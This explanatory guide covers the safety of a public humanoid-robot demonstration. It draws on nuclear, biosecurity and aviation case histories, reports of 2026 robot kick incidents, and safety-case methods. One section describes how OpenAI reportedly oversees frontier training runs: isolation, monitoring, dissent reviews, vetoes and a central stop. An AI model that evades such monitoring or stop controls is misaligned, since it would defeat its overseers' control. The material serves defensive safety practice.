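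The developer can find many shared causes of failure in an afternoon with the bay empty. Staff disconnect the robot's battery, cover its camera, freeze its main computer and switch off its radio, one at a time, and record which safeguards stop working. If covering the camera disables both the controller's obstacle avoidance and the monitor, the two should count as one safeguard in the calculation.

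This test will not reveal a wrong number in the design, so someone who did not build the robot should check that each speed, mass and stopping distance used for the fence and the monitor comes from a measurement.

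## Visitors, operators and changes on the day

Correct speeds and stopping distances protect visitors only if the bay has not changed between the developer's tests and the start of the show. People keep changing it, often for good reasons, such as cooling a hot room or helping a guest at the back to see.

A shortcut also looks safer each time nothing goes wrong. Suppose that running the robot with the gate open causes an accident one time in 200. Staff would have a 78% chance of doing it 50 times without an accident, and by then it would be routine. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which traces how NASA came to accept damaged seals in the space shuttle's boosters before the 1986 accident.

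### Doors and interlocks

Heat is a likely reason for someone to prop open the door of the shielded room. A person at rest gives off about 100 watts, so 40 visitors give off 4 kilowatts. If the room holds 360 cubic metres of air and the walls absorb none of the heat, the air warms by about 11°C in a 20-minute demonstration. Real walls absorb some of the heat, but someone will probably still prop the door open.

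Complaints about stuffy air in rehearsal are an early sign that people may open the door during a show. The developer should fit fans behind the shielded vents, since a rule against opening the door won't cool the room. To keep the temperature rise to 5°C, the fans have to move about 0.7 cubic metres of air a second. Staff can admit latecomers between shows, and a contact on the door can light a lamp at the operator's desk whenever the door opens. In case of fire, the door must still open from the inside without a key.

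The gate in the fence needs an interlock, a device that stops the machine or keeps it from starting when the gate is open. Technicians can defeat a simple one by taping a magnet over its switch. In a 2006 survey by the German accident insurers, safety specialists estimated that workers bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines at least some of the time.

People usually bypass the switch to save time. If every entry to the bay requires a three-minute restart and a technician goes in ten times in an afternoon, a bypass saves half an hour. Signs of a bypass include tape or a loose magnet near the switch, or a rehearsal log that shows ten entries to the bay but only two restarts.

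The developer can remove much of the motive for bypassing the switch by making the restart faster. A coded switch, which responds only to its own matching part, is also harder to bypass than one that responds to any magnet. *Robotics Safety*, the University of Illinois' guide for its researchers, recommends a mode with reduced speed and full operator control for adjustments that someone has to make beside the moving robot. This gives technicians a permitted way to do the job, so they have less reason to improvise.

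### Visitors and the view

A person needs about half a metre of fence to see properly. If the presenter speaks from one side of the 6 m bay and all 40 visitors gather there, 12 fit at the front and 28 stand behind. Those at the back will push forward, hold phones over the fence or lift children onto their shoulders. The developer can test for crowding in rehearsal by asking 40 colleagues to stand where the visitors will and watching whether they move the rope.

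Opening all four sides gives 24 m of fence, or 48 places at the front. If the developer adds an outer barrier 1 m from the fence, people stand farther back but more of them can see, because the barrier is 32 m long and has room for 64. A screen showing a close-up of the robot's feet gives visitors another reason to stay back.

A painted line or a chain is not enough for this robot. The University of Illinois recommends such markers only where the risk is low, and treats lights and alarms as additions to a barrier.

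An important guest may ask to shake the robot's hand, and a junior attendant will find it hard to refuse. The developer should announce before the demonstration that nobody enters the bay while the robot has power. The attendant needs a stop button and permission to use it without asking anyone, even if the guest is paying for the project.

### Late changes to the script and software

When a show goes well, the presenter may want to add something. Trouble often starts with a question such as "Could it also wave to the children?" or with an item in the running order with no test date beside it. The robot's 30 clean runs covered the planned routine, so they provide little evidence about a new movement.

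The developer can leave untested movements off the robot. At the museum in Xiangyang, the operator could set off a spinning kick while children stood around the robot. The operator could not have selected the kick by mistake if it had not been on the controller's menu. This protects against an operator's mistake, but the robot's legs can still kick, so the fence is still needed.

Software changes are harder to see. Suppose a technician finds a fault at six in the evening and the doors open at ten the next morning. Repeating the 30 runs would take ten hours of walking, not counting charging or resets, so the team will be tempted to call the fix small and do only two runs. Early signs of such a change include a new version number and a laptop left connected to the robot overnight.

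A better plan is to stop all changes several days before the show and keep a copy of the tested software. The developer can then compare that copy with the software installed for the show by using a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. The comparison has to include the learned model and the settings as well as the program, because a speed limit may be a single number in a settings file. If the hashes differ, the team should restore the tested copy or postpone the show.

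### Louis Slotin's demonstration

The best-known death in a laboratory demonstration happened at Los Alamos, where scientists had designed the first atomic bombs. When a plutonium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. A piece of plutonium is critical when each split causes, on average, one more. Surrounding the plutonium with material that reflects neutrons back into it brings it closer to critical. The scientists measured how close a bomb core was to critical by moving reflectors towards it by hand.

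On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian, a physicist, dropped a heavy reflecting brick onto such an assembly and received a fatal dose of radiation. In response, the laboratory began requiring at least two people for each experiment and instruments that gave an audible warning.

Louis Slotin was working with the same core nine months later, on 21 May 1946. According to *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (Los Alamos, 2000), he was showing colleagues how to bring the 6.2 kg sphere almost to critical inside two half-shells of beryllium. One edge of the upper shell rested on the lower one, and a screwdriver blade held up the opposite edge. Slotin held the upper shell with his thumb through a hole in the top and moved the screwdriver outwards to narrow the gap.

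The screwdriver slipped and the shell dropped into place. The chain reaction grew far faster than anyone could respond. The burst ended when the heat expanded the plutonium enough. Slotin threw the shell onto the floor, but he had already received about 2,100 rem, several times a fatal dose. He died nine days later. The seven other people in the room received between 37 and 360 rem and survived the immediate effects.

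Later accounts add that Slotin had removed the spacers that normally kept the shells apart and had done the demonstration about a dozen times. Twelve successes rule out only failure rates above 22%, by the exact form of the rule of three. The rules adopted after Daghlian's death did not help, because a second person cannot catch a falling shell and a warning during the burst comes too late. Having more people in the room increased the number who received a dose.

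After Slotin's death, Los Alamos stopped doing these experiments by hand. Hugh Paxton's *A History of Critical Experiments at Pajarito Site* (1983) describes the machines used instead, which operators controlled from about a quarter of a mile away. Because radiation spreads out with the square of the distance, the dose from a burst at 400 m is at most 1/160,000 of the dose at 1 m. In some of the later machines, the moving half rose from below to meet the fixed half. If its support failed, gravity pulled the halves apart, whereas in Slotin's experiment it had pushed them together.

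The robot's operator should stand outside the fence, and visitors should see details on a screen. The developer should also ask what happens if someone's hand slips. Unlike a stop button, which the operator has to find and press, a switch that stops the robot when the operator lets go doesn't depend on a steady hand.

### The drains at Pirbright

Unlike Slotin's split-second mistake, the weakness at Pirbright, in southern England, had lasted for years. Two main organisations on the site worked with live foot-and-mouth virus, which spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs. The Institute for Animal Health was a research laboratory, and Merial made vaccines. On 3 August 2007 the government confirmed the disease in cattle a few miles away. The strain closely matched one that both organisations were using and that was no longer circulating in animals.

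The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) led an investigation and published *Final report on potential breaches of biosecurity at the Pirbright site 2007* that September. It set out a likely route:

1. Merial gave its waste water a first chemical treatment, which could leave some live virus.
2. The water then ran through underground drains towards a second treatment plant, run by the institute, which would kill the rest.
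3. The drains were old, with leaking joints, damage from tree roots and unsealed manholes. Heavy rain that July made it more likely that contaminated water would reach the soil.
4. Builders were digging on the site at the time. Their vehicles probably carried contaminated mud onto a road that passed the first infected farm.

The evidence that the virus escaped through the drains was circumstantial, as nobody could trace it along that route. But the investigators found an airborne release very unlikely, and the scale of the work suggested the drains. Merial grew the virus in batches of thousands of litres, while the institute used millilitres at a time.

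Live virus left the laboratory buildings, so the pipe to the second treatment plant was part of the containment, but nobody had maintained it to that standard. The laboratories' walls and air filters had little to do with the escape. A separate review led by Brian Spratt, a biologist at Imperial College London, found that people had known for several years that the pipes needed replacing. The institute, Merial and the government's farming department, Defra, had discussed replacing them but had not found the money.

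The investigators called for repairs to the drains and better control of vehicles and people entering and leaving the site. Defra had licensed and inspected the site while also paying for much of its work. A further review by Bill Callaghan, a former chair of HSE's governing commission, led to HSE taking over the inspections.

A demonstration depends on some parts that the developer shares with others. The building's manager may control the ventilation, and a hired crew may own the cable that runs through the shielded wall. If a fault appears on two successive lists without a name and a date beside it, the developer should assume that nobody is fixing it. Contractors need the same attention as visitors, because someone hanging a banner may move a fence panel to make room for a ladder.

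### Robot accidents in 2026

None of the robot accidents reported in 2026 shows an AI trying to escape. Most of what the public knows comes from short videos, and most of the causes were not published.

On 1 June, a robot kicked a boy in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region. The robot was probably a Unitree G1, according to the AI Incident Database. It was performing a choreographed routine with spectators at close range, according to Mint, an Indian newspaper. After the kick, the robot stumbled, recovered and continued the routine, so apparently nobody stopped it at once. The boy was not seriously hurt, but his mother said staff were slow to react, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*.

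The only account of who controlled the robot comes from the boy's parents, who said that staff were operating it and that it was not autonomous, according to RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026). This is weak evidence, because RT is a Russian state outlet and was passing on an allegation. The parents' account is compatible with a choreographed routine, because an operator can start a stored sequence with one button. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show, and HK's LegCo discussion* (2026) reports that the parents went to the police and that commentators called for buffer zones at such shows.

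In August, during practice for the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran past the finish line at full speed and hit a padded wall. It staggered back and fell, and sparks burst from its hip. A second robot, made by Unitree, hit an electrical box after a practice run. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, could not confirm that the first video was genuine, though footage from several angles suggests it was. The competition required robots to run autonomously, but Landymore does not say how the first robot was controlled during practice.

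The padding was in the right place, but the robots had too little room to stop. A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s, while the demonstration robot needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s. The electrical box shows the need to check what lies beyond the end of the course.

In a third case, reported in September, an engineer in China stood beside a robot while operating it by remote control. According to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency that relied on Fox News and social media videos, he stepped aside to avoid a kick from the robot, but seconds later another kick knocked the controller out of his hands. He picked it up and regained control, and nobody was hurt. Neither the developers nor the authorities had announced a cause.

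Whatever the cause, the engineer was holding the controls within reach of the robot's leg. The University of Illinois advises placing the main controls outside the hazardous area, with a clear view of the machine. A second person with a separate stop button, standing elsewhere, could stop the robot if the first operator dropped the controller.

The Xiangyang accident happened in 2025 but became widely known only in August 2026. It is the clearest case because the museum blamed an operator's mistake. However, OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the harm to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior".

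紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026) gives a mother's account of the security video from a science museum where a robot kicked her five-year-old daughter in the face. She said the children were standing around the robot when it approached under the operator's control, took two steps and spun with its leg raised, and that her daughter had not moved. She disputed the museum's description of the event as a rehearsal, because the kindergarten had gone there to watch robots perform. She also said the family had asked several times for the operator's training records, the robot's logs and an investigation report, but had received none of them. A developer should save the logs and video after every show, because without them nobody can tell an operator's mistake from a software fault.

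### The law on showing unapproved machinery

Under Article 4(2) of the European Union regulation on machinery, member states may not ban the display of a non-compliant machine at a fair, provided that a sign states that the machine does not comply and will not be made available on the market until it does. A sign that reads only "prototype" does not meet this condition.

The sign permits the display but does not replace the protective measures that the same article requires during demonstrations. Article 5 allows each country to set its own rules for protecting people while a machine is in use, so the developer has to check both national law and the venue's conditions.

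The exemption for research machines in laboratories may not apply once a robot leaves the building. A developer who takes the robot to a trade fair would have difficulty arguing that the exhibition hall is a laboratory, and should put up the sign.

A late update can also have legal consequences for someone who shows a robot bought from another company. The regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require certain new protection, such as a guard that involves altering the safety controls. Whoever makes such a change generally takes on the manufacturer's duties. An update that raises the robot's top speed might qualify, while a new dance routine might not.

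The older Machinery Directive, which has a very similar clause on exhibitions, applies until the regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027. A Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms this date. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 did not change the date, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe. The amendments require the European Commission to add rules for high-risk AI in machines by 2 August 2028.

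In October 2026 China's market regulator announced the country's first six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Five cover matters such as the robot's structure, perception and decision-making, and the sixth covers platforms for simulated testing. The announcement does not include a distance for spectators.

### The hour before the doors open

The University of Illinois recommends no more than nine steps in a procedure, with a signature where someone has to verify the result. For the walking robot, the last hour could go like this:

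1. Compare the hash of the software, learned model and settings with the tested version. If it differs, restore the tested copy and do a full run before continuing.
2. Walk round the fence with a photograph from the day of the impact test. Pull on every panel, check the bolts, and look for tape or magnets at the gate switch.
3. Clear the bay of bottles, tools and anything else the robot could throw or trip over.
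4. Shut the shielded door and run the fans. Repeat the network test, then call someone on the wired telephone.
5. With the bay empty of people, run the robot at full speed and press each stop button in turn. Measure how far the robot travels on today's floor, and compare the distance with the limit in the plan.
6. Start the robot again and open the gate from outside. The robot must stop, and it must stay stopped when the gate closes.
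7. Set the outer barrier 1 m from the fence and put the attendants in their places. Crouch to a child's height and look for gaps.
8. Read the routine aloud with the presenter and the operator. Cross out any movement without a test date, and remind everyone that they may stop the show.
9. Have each person sign for the checks they made, and let one named person open the doors. If anyone changes something after signing, repeat the checks it affects while the visitors wait outside.

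## Deciding whether the demonstration may go ahead

The checks in the last hour only confirm that nothing has changed since someone approved the demonstration. The approval has to come while there is still time to build something or cancel the invitations. Whoever gives it will have impact tests, stopping distances and run counts from several people, and has to judge whether together they justify letting 40 visitors in.

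### Writing the safety case

A safety case organises that evidence. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie each case to a given context, so a case for the robot in its bay does not cover the same robot in a shopping centre.

The author begins with a top claim that is specific enough to be proved wrong. "The robot is safe" is too vague, but a usable claim for the invented robot would be "During one 20-minute showing of the tested routine, in this bay, to 40 visitors behind the outer barrier, the nearest visitor's risk of death is no more than 1 in a million."

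Under it come the claims that would make it true, each with its evidence and the events that would cancel it:

| Claim | Evidence | The claim lapses if |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard list covers everything the hardware can do | Measured speeds, reach and grip, checked by someone who did not build the robot | Anyone fits a new part or leaves an object in the bay |
| The barriers keep the robot, and anything it throws, away from visitors | Impact tests at the weakest points | Anyone moves a panel, or visitors pass the outer barrier |
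| The robot seldom does anything dangerous | Clean runs of the final version on this floor | The software changes, or the robot touches the fence in any run |
| The operator can stop it | Stopping distances measured with the main computer frozen | Today's stopping distance is longer than the plan allows |
| Visitors can get out if the battery burns | A timed drill with 40 colleagues | More than 40 people come, or something blocks the exit |

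The third column lets staff use the case on the day of the demonstration. Without it, a case approved in March may still be on file in June, when half of it is out of date.

Splitting a claim into parts can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the top claim depends on all five of these claims, and the developer is 95% sure of each. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Some claims can make up for the failure of others, which reduces the risk. For example, if the fence holds, the robot can charge at it any number of times without doing harm. The author should therefore mark which claims must all hold and which can substitute for one another.

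### Arguing towards the wanted answer

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe.

The Nimrod had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a few years before the accident. The Nimrod Review (2009), an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

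Carelessness was only part of the problem. Someone whose job is to show that a machine is safe will look for evidence that it is, and can nearly always find some. The robot's developer, for example, found 3,030 clean runs. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would start from what could go wrong.

Defenders of safety cases answer that the method can include its own opposition. Engineers use the word "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim even though the evidence offered for it is true. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, want every case to contain a negative account alongside the positive one. For the robot, that account might include:

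- The fence withstood the blow, but the tester used a sandbag, and the robot's foot is metal.
- The robot stopped in 2 m, but its battery was half empty and its motors were weaker than they will be at the show.
- A second engineer approved the hazard list, but she reports to the manager who sent out the invitations.

The developer can answer a defeater with new evidence, change the design so that the defeater no longer applies, or record it as part of the residual risk. *Defeater Cards* (2026) covers how to keep track of such doubts, but for a small demonstration a numbered list with an owner for each entry would be enough. If the list is empty, probably nobody has looked for defeaters.

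Barrett and colleagues also worry that a good safety case is less of a sign than it used to be that its writers understood the system. Teams now write safety cases under time pressure, and AI tools can produce a document that reads well even though nobody understands it. They therefore ask whoever makes the decision to show understanding by explaining, reasoning, predicting, challenging and revising, and to list what they do not understand and whether it matters.

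Whoever approves the robot's demonstration could be asked to answer a few questions without the file open. One is where the robot's head would hit the fence if someone pressed the stop button while it was walking at full speed from the middle of the bay. The answer is about 0.83 m up, the height of a small child's chest. Another is which calculations leave something out, and whether their results are still close enough. The calculation for a full water bottle can safely leave out air resistance, but it isn't safe to treat the mesh as rigid if people can lean on it.

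The method is new, and Barrett and colleagues have tried it on only two scenarios, one of them about an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working beside people. They found that looking for gaps in understanding changed the design of the system as well as the document. But they were judging a method they had helped devise, and they have not yet put their questions to a real decision-maker.

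### Safety cases for AI training

Buhl and colleagues suggested in 2024 that both AI companies and their regulators could use safety cases. The idea moved closer to practice after the break-in at Hugging Face. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

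The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

1. The training team writes the case. It covers how the team trains the model to behave, how it isolates the model, and how it monitors the model during the run.
2. A different team member writes a dissent, looking for holes in the case and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case, among them the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
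4. Internal overseers can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims.
5. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, a prepared plan for pausing every affected run takes effect at once.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model by staff or customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI has also built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command, without relying on each job to shut itself down. A separate stop control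 is sensible for both software and robots, but a robot walking at 2 m/s would cover 70 m in 35 seconds.

OpenAI's leaders now want other companies to do something similar. In December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported their proposal to require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross an agreed capability limit. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this. It would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures.

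The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the September guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI followed them in full, but doubts they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that they rely on lists, which cover only what their writers thought of. He would also count an attempt at something forbidden as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. Under the stricter score for the robot's runs, a charge that ends just short of the fence already counts as an incident.

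According to Barrett and colleagues, a company that buys its AI from a frontier developer could build on a safety case for the model, but these developers do not currently supply one. If the walking robot's controller came from another company, the robot's developer would have to treat the controller as an unknown and rely on the barriers.

All the vetoes 卜 describes belong to employees of the company that wants the model. American nuclear testers also had to review their own work, and did so for every test over many years.

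### Baneberry and the Containment Evaluation Panel

In December 1970, an underground nuclear test called Baneberry vented within minutes. It released 6.7 million curies of radioactivity, more than a hundred times the total from all American tests over the next 18 years, and monitors tracked the material as far as the Canadian border. A 1963 treaty prohibited underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's territory.

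Investigators first blamed undetected groundwater, which the explosion would have turned to steam, but later analysis discredited that explanation. A mid-1970s study by Systems, Science and Software, *A scenario for the containment failure of Baneberry*, attributed the failure to the rock at the firing point, which was more than half clay and had almost no strength. Normally the rock springs back after the shock wave passes and locks tightly around the cavity, closing cracks that gas could escape through, but this clay was too weak to do so. *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989) adds two other likely contributors, a buried face of hard rock that reflected the shock and a fault that gave the gas a way out, but still calls the exact cause a mystery.

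The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, stopped testing for seven months. It reorganised its review panel, added members who knew about geology and groundwater, and renamed it the Containment Evaluation Panel. The reorganised panel first met in March 1971.

It had a chairman and up to 11 members. Six represented organisations: the weapons laboratories at Livermore and Los Alamos, Sandia National Laboratory, the Defense Nuclear Agency, the US Geological Survey and the Desert Research Institute. Another three to five joined for their own expertise. A drill-hole test reached them, and went on from them, like this:

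1. The laboratory that wanted the test proposed a site. The Geological Survey examined it for features that had caused trouble before, such as faults, clay, water, hard rock nearby, and carbonate rock, which gives off gas when heated.
2. After drilling the hole, the laboratory collected samples and measurements, and the Survey checked its interpretation of them.
3. The laboratory presented the site and its plan for sealing the hole to the panel.
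4. Each member gave a separate judgement, usually on their own subject, though they could comment on anything. The panel did not vote.
5. Each member also put the test in a category. A meant high confidence in containment, B meant less but still adequate confidence, and C meant some doubt. A member could also decline to choose.
6. The chairman summarised these judgements in a recommendation to the manager of the Nevada test site.
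7. The manager decided whether to request permission to fire. Every member's statement and category went into the request and stayed there.

The panel's charter also restricted what members could take into account: "Considerations of cost, schedules, and test objectives shall not enter into the review". An expert who knows that a delay will cost millions may give a doubt less weight without noticing.

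The panel only advised the manager and could not stop a test. Even so, by 1989 no manager had submitted a request for a test that any member had graded C. The permanent record probably helped, because it would show that a manager had overruled a geologist, and investigators would read it first if the test vented.

The procedure still left officials to weigh the risk of a test against its value. Before the Diagonal Line test in November 1971, the panel predicted that gas would probably seep out hours or days later, but not enough to detect outside the site. The officials decided the test was worth the risk. Gas did seep out, and monitors detected it outside the site.

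The panel was less independent than its charter suggests. Livermore and Los Alamos designed the bombs, and the manager who received its advice also appointed its chairman. James Carothers, who took the chair in 1971, had previously run Livermore's test programme. He wrote in the Defense Nuclear Agency's book of interviews that containment is basically "whatever someone in the appropriate position of authority says it is". The panel took it to mean that normal equipment detected no radioactivity off the site, and that nothing unexpected escaped on the site within 24 hours.

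### Three vessels and a leak check

Some tests took place in tunnels because the engineers wanted to expose equipment to the bomb's radiation and then get the equipment back. They built three containment vessels, one inside another, with plugs of concrete or strong grout 3 to 9 m thick between them:

- Vessel I protected the equipment. Radiation travelled down a pipe more than 300 m long to reach it, and heavy doors then shut the pipe before the debris arrived. The first pair closed within 0.03 seconds.
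- Vessel II protected the tunnels, so that the engineers could use them again even if they lost the equipment. Its plugs could withstand about 68 times normal air pressure and 540°C.
- Vessel III existed only to keep radioactive material out of the air. Its plugs could withstand about 34 times normal air pressure and 260°C.

The engineers designed each vessel to contain the explosion even if the others failed. The outer plugs could be weaker because gas that leaked outwards would expand into a larger space and cool. A gas-tight door at the tunnel entrance provided a further safeguard.

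Before each test, the engineers closed the whole system, pumped in gas containing a tracer at 2 pounds per square inch, and searched for the tracer outside. The plugs of vessel III were designed to withstand 500 pounds per square inch, so the check used 1/250 of their design pressure. It could reveal an unsealed hole, but it did not test whether a plug was strong enough. The robot's fence needs both kinds of test, a hard blow some days before the show to check its strength and a tug on every panel in the last hour to find any left unfastened.

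The Mighty Oak test of April 1986 showed why there were three vessels. The doors nearest the bomb failed, and the last door on the pipe was exposed to 1,400 pounds per square inch and about 1,100°C, well above its design limits of 1,000 pounds per square inch and 540°C. Its centre gave way after 50 seconds. Radioactive material passed through vessels I and II, but vessel III held it. The engineers lost equipment worth $32 million.

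A year earlier, for the Misty Rain test, they had left out vessel II because the tunnels were so large. Eight panel members gave that plan an A and one gave it a B. During the test, two doors stopped a few centimetres short of closing and a third closed only a fifth of the way. Some radioactive material leaked into the tunnels, and the engineers later vented it deliberately to recover their equipment. Nobody was hurt, but vessel II would have been useful as another layer of containment.

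### What escaped, and what the ratings missed

From 1971 to 1988, American underground tests released about 54,000 curies:

| Source | Curies |
|---|---|
| Four containment failures and four slow seeps | 11,500 |
| Drilling, sampling and sealing holes after 108 tests | 5,500 |
| Deliberate purging of tunnels after ten tests | About 37,000 |

Nearly 80% came from normal operations and controlled purging. A person who stood at the worst point on the site boundary for every test would have received an extra dose equal to 32 minutes of natural background radiation.

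This is a good record, but the categories make the barriers look slightly more reliable than they were. The purge after Mighty Oak released 36,000 of the 54,000 curies, and the engineers had to purge those tunnels because two of the three vessels had failed. The panel did not count Mighty Oak as a containment failure because the release was intentional and filtered. A developer could make a demonstration's barriers look better in the same way by reporting that no visitor was hurt in a show where the robot broke through the fence but did not reach the outer barrier.

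The four acknowledged failures came from more than 200 tests, a rate of just under 2%. Panel members had rated all four tests well. Riola, which leaked in 1980, had eight A's, and the panel had already made the laboratory move it from a worse site. No test with a C went ahead, so nobody can tell whether such tests would have failed more often. The panel never gave a numerical value for "adequate" confidence. Releases fell enormously after 1970, but the engineers changed their choice of sites and sealing methods at the same time, so the panel can be credited with only part of the drop.

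The most serious accident involved a risk that the panel did not assess. In February 1984 nine members gave an A to a tunnel test called Midas Myth, and all its radioactive material stayed in vessel I. Three hours after the explosion, the ground above the tunnel collapsed, injuring several people, one of whom later died of complications. Tests in vertical shafts with the same yield and depth had sometimes caused such craters, but no tunnel test had, so nobody had analyzed the possibility.

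For the robot, three reviewers would be enough: a mechanical engineer, a control engineer and someone who manages crowds. At least one should come from outside the company, and none should report to the person who wants the show. Each reviewer grades every hazard A, B or C in writing before hearing the others' views. They should grade fire and crowding as well as the robot's movements, because an A for "the robot stays in the bay" does not cover a blocked exit. The venue's safety manager then decides, but any C postpones the show until someone has fixed the problem.

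### Letting the robot out in stages

Reviewers can judge only the plan, which will contain mistakes. A staged release reveals them while their consequences are still small. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn that showing a system can do something does not establish how reliably it does it. They recommend widening a system's freedom to act only where there is evidence that it stays within its authority, that someone can detect its failures, and that it can recover safely.

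| Stage | What the team does | When to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Searches for the worst failures, such as a fall towards the fence on a slippery patch | The team has a safeguard for each one |
| Inert materials | Swings a 35 kg weight into the fence and throws full bottles at the top of the bay | Nothing gets through or comes loose |
| Supervised runs | Walks the robot on a slack tether and then without it, with everyone outside the fence | The planned number of clean runs is complete |
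| Injected faults | Cuts the radio link, covers a camera, freezes the main computer and lowers the battery voltage, one at a time | The robot stops within the planned distance every time |
| Visitors | Invites ten adults who know the risks, and later the full 40 | A review of the logs and video finds no surprises |

Tests can use inert materials in place of dangerous ones. A chemical laboratory can run its robots with coloured water, which makes drips easy to see and is safe to spill. But water can't show whether a reaction will overheat, and a swinging weight used to test a barrier doesn't keep pushing as a robot's legs might. Each stage of testing therefore misses something that only a later stage can show.

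The team injects faults after the supervised runs because a robot that falls when its computer freezes may need repairs, and a repaired robot is slightly different from the one that completed the runs. If it needs a new part, the team should repeat some of those runs. When something fails, the team returns to the earliest stage that could have caught the problem. For example, if the gate latch springs open during the injected faults, the team repeats the swinging-weight test.

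OpenAI also changes its safeguards from stage to stage. During research it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. As a model gains access to more of the world, the company relies more on how it has trained the model to behave. It has little choice, because customers want a model that can reach their files. The robot's visitors have only come to watch, so the fence can stay at every stage.

### The decision for the robot

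Under the original plan, visitors stand at the 2 m fence, the arms move at full speed, and the operator has a wireless stop button outside the shielded room. The reviewers would have the following in front of them:

| Hazard | Safeguard | Evidence | Gap | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot charges or falls against the fence | Mesh fence | A calculated blow of up to 276 J | Nobody has struck this fence, and visitors can lean on it | Test it at the posts, latch and lower edge, and add an outer barrier |
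| It throws or kicks something over the fence | The same fence | A bottle could cross the fence line 3.8 m up | The fence is 1.8 m too low, and nobody has measured the feet | Slow the arms, clear the bay, and add a net or a higher screen |
| The operator cannot stop it | Wireless button | It worked in rehearsal with the door open | The shielding may block it when the door is shut | Wire the stop and put the operator inside the room |
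| It misbehaves more often than expected | Learned controller | 3,000 simulated runs and 30 real ones | The room was empty, and up to 10% of real runs could still go wrong | Complete 300 real runs with staff as visitors |
| The battery burns | None | None | 40 people would share a closed room with the smoke | Fit a smaller battery and smoke extraction, and time an exit drill |
| Someone outside sends it commands | Shielded room | A rating of 80 dB | Doors open, and cables pass through the wall | Remove unused radios and test the network on the day |
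| A guest or technician enters the bay | Gate | None | The robot can move while the gate is open | Fit an interlock, and let nobody in while the power is on |

The demonstration should not go ahead as planned. The shielding deals with one of the seven rows, and the simulations contribute to another. A reviewer would have good reason to give a C for the thrown bottle, the stop button and the battery.

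It would be acceptable after these changes:

1. **A net over the bay, or a higher screen.** Slower arms cannot throw a bottle over the fence, but the legs may still kick something over it. While the robot walks at 2 m/s, each foot stands still for about half the time, so it has to swing forward at about 4 m/s on average. A light, bouncy object can leave a heavy foot at up to twice the foot's speed, or 8 m/s. It needs only 6.3 m/s to rise 2 m.
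2. **More distance.** An outer barrier 1 m from the fence keeps visitors clear of the mesh when it bulges.
3. **A wired stop.** A slack cable from an overhead frame carries the stop circuit to the robot. If the cable breaks or pulls out, the motors lose power.
4. **Lower speed.** A hardware limit keeps the hands below 3.1 m/s. The routine walks at 1 m/s, but the legs keep their full strength. Because the walking limit is only software, the fence must still withstand a charge at 2 m/s.
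5. **More real runs.** The 300 runs start after the team has made all the other changes, because the robot may walk differently with a cable on its back.
6. **A smaller battery and a way out.** A battery of 150 watt-hours is enough for the show with half as much again in reserve, and it holds less than a third of the original energy. The smoke extraction and the exit drill are still necessary.

With these changes, the nearest visitor's risk of death stays within 1 in a million if the system completes 300 clean runs and the fence fails at most once in 100 blows. To justify the figure for the fence, the team can swing the 35 kg weight from 1.6 m, which delivers twice the energy of the worst blow. The calculation leaves out fire, so the reviewers have to judge that risk from the drill.

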